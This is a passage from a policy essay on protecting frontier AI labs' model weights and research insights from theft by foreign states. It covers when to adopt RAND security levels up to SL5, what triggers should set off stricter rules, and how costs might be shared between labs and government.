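### An order of work

Security measures differ in how long they take to build and how much they disrupt research once in place. A lab should adopt quick, painless measures now, whatever it believes about spies. It should also start now on measures that are slow to build but cause little disruption during construction. Rules that it could impose quickly but that would make everyone's work harder can wait for a trigger, a sign chosen in advance that sets off a prepared plan.

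SL5 is slow to implement and disruptive, so it helps to split its lead time into preparation and activation, as the SL5 Task Force plans to do. Suppose the total lead time is five years, with activation taking the last six months, and the governing date is the end of 2031. The lab would then start preparing at the end of 2026 but would not impose the harshest rules until the middle of 2031. Nevo similarly argues for developing the tools without necessarily deploying all of them, and says that having this option does not in itself slow AI progress. Preparing does cost money, and the lab may never use what it has built.

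The table below applies this to weights and insights. The measures come from RAND's levels and the Task Force's draft standard, but the sorting is partly judgement.

| When | For weights | For insights |
|---|---|---|
| Put in place now | Fewer people with access, no forgotten copies, a second person to approve access | Telling only the teams that need to know, exit procedures for leavers, no personal devices for research |
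| Begin now, finish in a few years | Isolated buildings, chips that protect the weights, checks on suppliers | Soundproofed and shielded rooms, staff vetting, teams whose work fits into separate compartments |
| Prepare now, impose on a trigger | No connection to outside networks, only approved code on machines that hold the weights | No remote work, limits on travel, nobody in more than one top compartment |

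Most of the top row should be uncontroversial. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that even their third level for insights, where staff start to notice the constraints, requires no more than what security-conscious defence contractors already do.

They advise any lab that might need level 3 or higher within several years to start preparing its buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. Chips may be the most urgent, because a lab can influence their security only while the chipmaker is still designing them, as Thiergart and colleagues point out.

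Shielded rooms are a riskier investment. Some of RAND's experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought they were essential for defending against states. The intelligence specialists probably know more about what states do, but they may be used to budgets and working conditions that a company would not accept.

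### Separate schedules for weights and insights

A lab can justify scheduling security by the threshold date for the weights of a released model that isn't dangerous, because a stolen copy loses most of its value within a year or two. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research needs protection from the day it exists, since it may be what a foreign state most wants.

Scheduling security around the threshold date makes little sense for insights, because a thief can use them in later models. The lab has to protect them from the day a state starts looking. But many insights lose their value in less time than it takes to build a secure room. A room started today will protect the ideas the lab has in three years, so the lab has to rely on quick measures for this year's ideas.

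A security schedule also shouldn't protect every idea equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest asking how long an insight will stay valuable, how easily it transfers to other models, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. For example, the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was easy for outsiders to notice and copy. Strict compartments are best kept for the few ideas that will stay valuable, transfer easily to other models, and can't be inferred from the product.

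The two schedules are not fully independent. Weights reveal some of the methods used to train them, so RAND's levels for insights build on its levels for weights. A lab that protected its researchers' conversations but not its weights would still lose some of its insights.

In the Task Force's draft, the physical requirements for a site depend on whether the lab fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of insights. The lab may therefore have to decide which threats to defend against when it plans its buildings, years before it knows which asset a foreign state will go after.

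### Attacker interest as a trigger

The labs' safety frameworks already use capabilities as triggers, and signs of attacker interest could in principle be triggers too. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which American intelligence agencies learn that foreign states know about a powerful unreleased model and may be planning to steal it. The government could then order a lockdown of the data centre, warn off the suspected attacker through diplomacy, disrupt its hackers, or help the lab improve its security quickly.

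In the scenario, the thief succeeds anyway, probably with an insider's help, while the lab and others are still discussing what to do about the model. Wasil and colleagues recommend agreeing on triggers in advance and practising the response in regular drills. They also note that a theft is easier to detect afterwards, when knowing about it is much less useful.

The best trigger would be a classified warning that a state has made a particular lab a priority. Another good one would be an operation that combines expensive methods, such as exploiting several unknown software flaws while trying to recruit an engineer, since few criminals could afford that. A rise in detected malicious emails is a poor trigger, because any lab that becomes famous will receive more of them, and better filters will catch more.

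States hide their interest, however, so a lab that waits for a sign of a top-priority operation may wait until after the theft. It can partly deal with this by tightening security when there is a warning and never relaxing it just because there has been none. It also needs those with better information to share it. IAPS wants the NSA to extend its existing voluntary partnerships for detecting threats to AI developers and the data centres that hold their models.

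Attackers also respond to a lab's defenses. If the lab protects its weights well, a foreign service may target its researchers, its suppliers or a competitor instead. A lab that counted only attempts on its weights would then see fewer of them and wrongly conclude that interest had fallen. Defensive steps can also attract attention. Gekker and colleagues warn that officially naming AI assets as strategic could advertise their value and vulnerability.

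Spies may infer from a sudden lockdown that the lab has made a breakthrough. If the lockdown takes six months to put in place, they have that long to act. The lab could reveal less by tightening some rules on a regular schedule, and by starting with the restrictions it can impose fastest on its most sensitive systems.

The most difficult objection is that states' interest may be constant. If several states have wanted the labs' secrets for years, a trigger based on interest has already fired, and a lab can conclude from it only that it is late, not when to do more.

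A security schedule should use two dates of interest, one for a state's standard operations (OC4) and one for its few top-priority operations (OC5). The NSA's statement suggests that the labs have already passed the first date, so they should reach SL4 as fast as they can without waiting for a trigger. Nothing public shows that a lab has become one of a state's top few targets, so the labs can prepare for SL5 now and put off its most disruptive rules.

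A lab would probably become a top target once it has a model that can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues give a lab approaching this point as a primary use case for SL5. A lab can test its models for this ability, though imperfectly, and use the results as its main trigger for SL5. A warning from an intelligence agency should be able to bring the date forward.

For SL5, then, the threshold and interest schedules give nearly the same date, and the labs are late by both. According to the Task Force's draft, OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and five years before that is 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, labs will probably reach thresholds for automated research before anyone reaches SL5. The two schedules differ mostly on SL4 and on insights.

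A lab may also reach its trigger before its preparations are complete. It would then have to delay the model, keep it in whatever small secure facility exists, or accept the risk of theft. The lab should choose in advance, because it will be under great pressure from competitors then.

### Who should pay

The invented example also shows why a lab may do too little. Suppose a theft after the threshold still causes 10 units of loss, but the lab bears only 1 and the rest of the country bears 9. Early hardening then saves the lab 0.3 units whether or not the threshold comes early. If hardening costs 0.4 units, the lab will wait however likely an early threshold is, because most of the loss from a theft after the threshold would fall on others. For the country as a whole, the same measure is worthwhile at an 8% probability of an early threshold.

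Nevo gives two reasons why market forces won't produce enough security. The first is that some security failures don't hurt the company's profits. For example, a foreign state might plant a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, and the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. The second is that a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

These problems need different remedies. A rule binding every American lab would remove the competitive disadvantage among them at little public expense, though it would not bind their Chinese competitors. It would also make labs buy protection that benefits others. But a rule can't make a company do what only a government can, such as run counterintelligence operations or set up sites with classified protections.

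Gekker and colleagues think only SL5 needs government support. If they are right, a fair division would be for labs to pay for everything up to SL4, under a common requirement if they won't do so voluntarily, and for the public to share the cost of SL5. Some of the paper's contributors have a disclosed stake in this because they work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to labs and governments and could gain business from more public spending.

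The labs can raise enormous sums themselves, but if they expect public money, they may put off work they would otherwise have paid for. Governments could limit this by paying only for results that an outside auditor has checked. Gekker and colleagues suggest tax incentives, promises to buy from labs that reach a verified security level, and liability protection for labs that follow verified good practice.

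Other proposals would reward security with things that labs badly need. Thiergart suggested cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, for labs that reach a certain level of security. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) proposed using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to speed up data centre construction while requiring stronger security. Either could persuade a lab to build security in from the start. But cheaper power and waived rules also burden other electricity users or people who live near the site.

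Nevo's plan is the most ambitious. After the pilot facilities, the government would spend tens of billions of dollars building full-scale SL5 data centres. It would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would also attack strategically important AI systems every quarter to find their weaknesses. Labs would no longer have to build such sites alone, but a shared site might put several labs' most valuable models in one place.

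Vetting staff is a cheaper way for the government to help, and companies would struggle to do it well alone. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending government clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or checking them for links to foreign intelligence without granting a formal clearance. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a civilian precedent.

So far, American officials have mostly offered information and cooperation. The NSA says it is working with the labs to defend against foreign intelligence services, but its statement gave no details of the help and did not mention money. In November 2026, a joint report on Chinese AI models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended sharing threat information, strengthening defences and penalising those who copy American models illicitly.

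The labs have asked for some of this. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* reports that AI companies called on President Trump to confront industrial espionage and make it easier for them to work with national security departments. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should go further and treat lab security as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision".

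If the government does accept that responsibility, it will have to keep paying for years. Gekker and colleagues warn that a programme of five years or more has to survive changes of administration and shifting budgets. A lab that relies on public money for its secure buildings therefore needs a multi-year funding commitment before construction starts, and getting one adds to the lead time.
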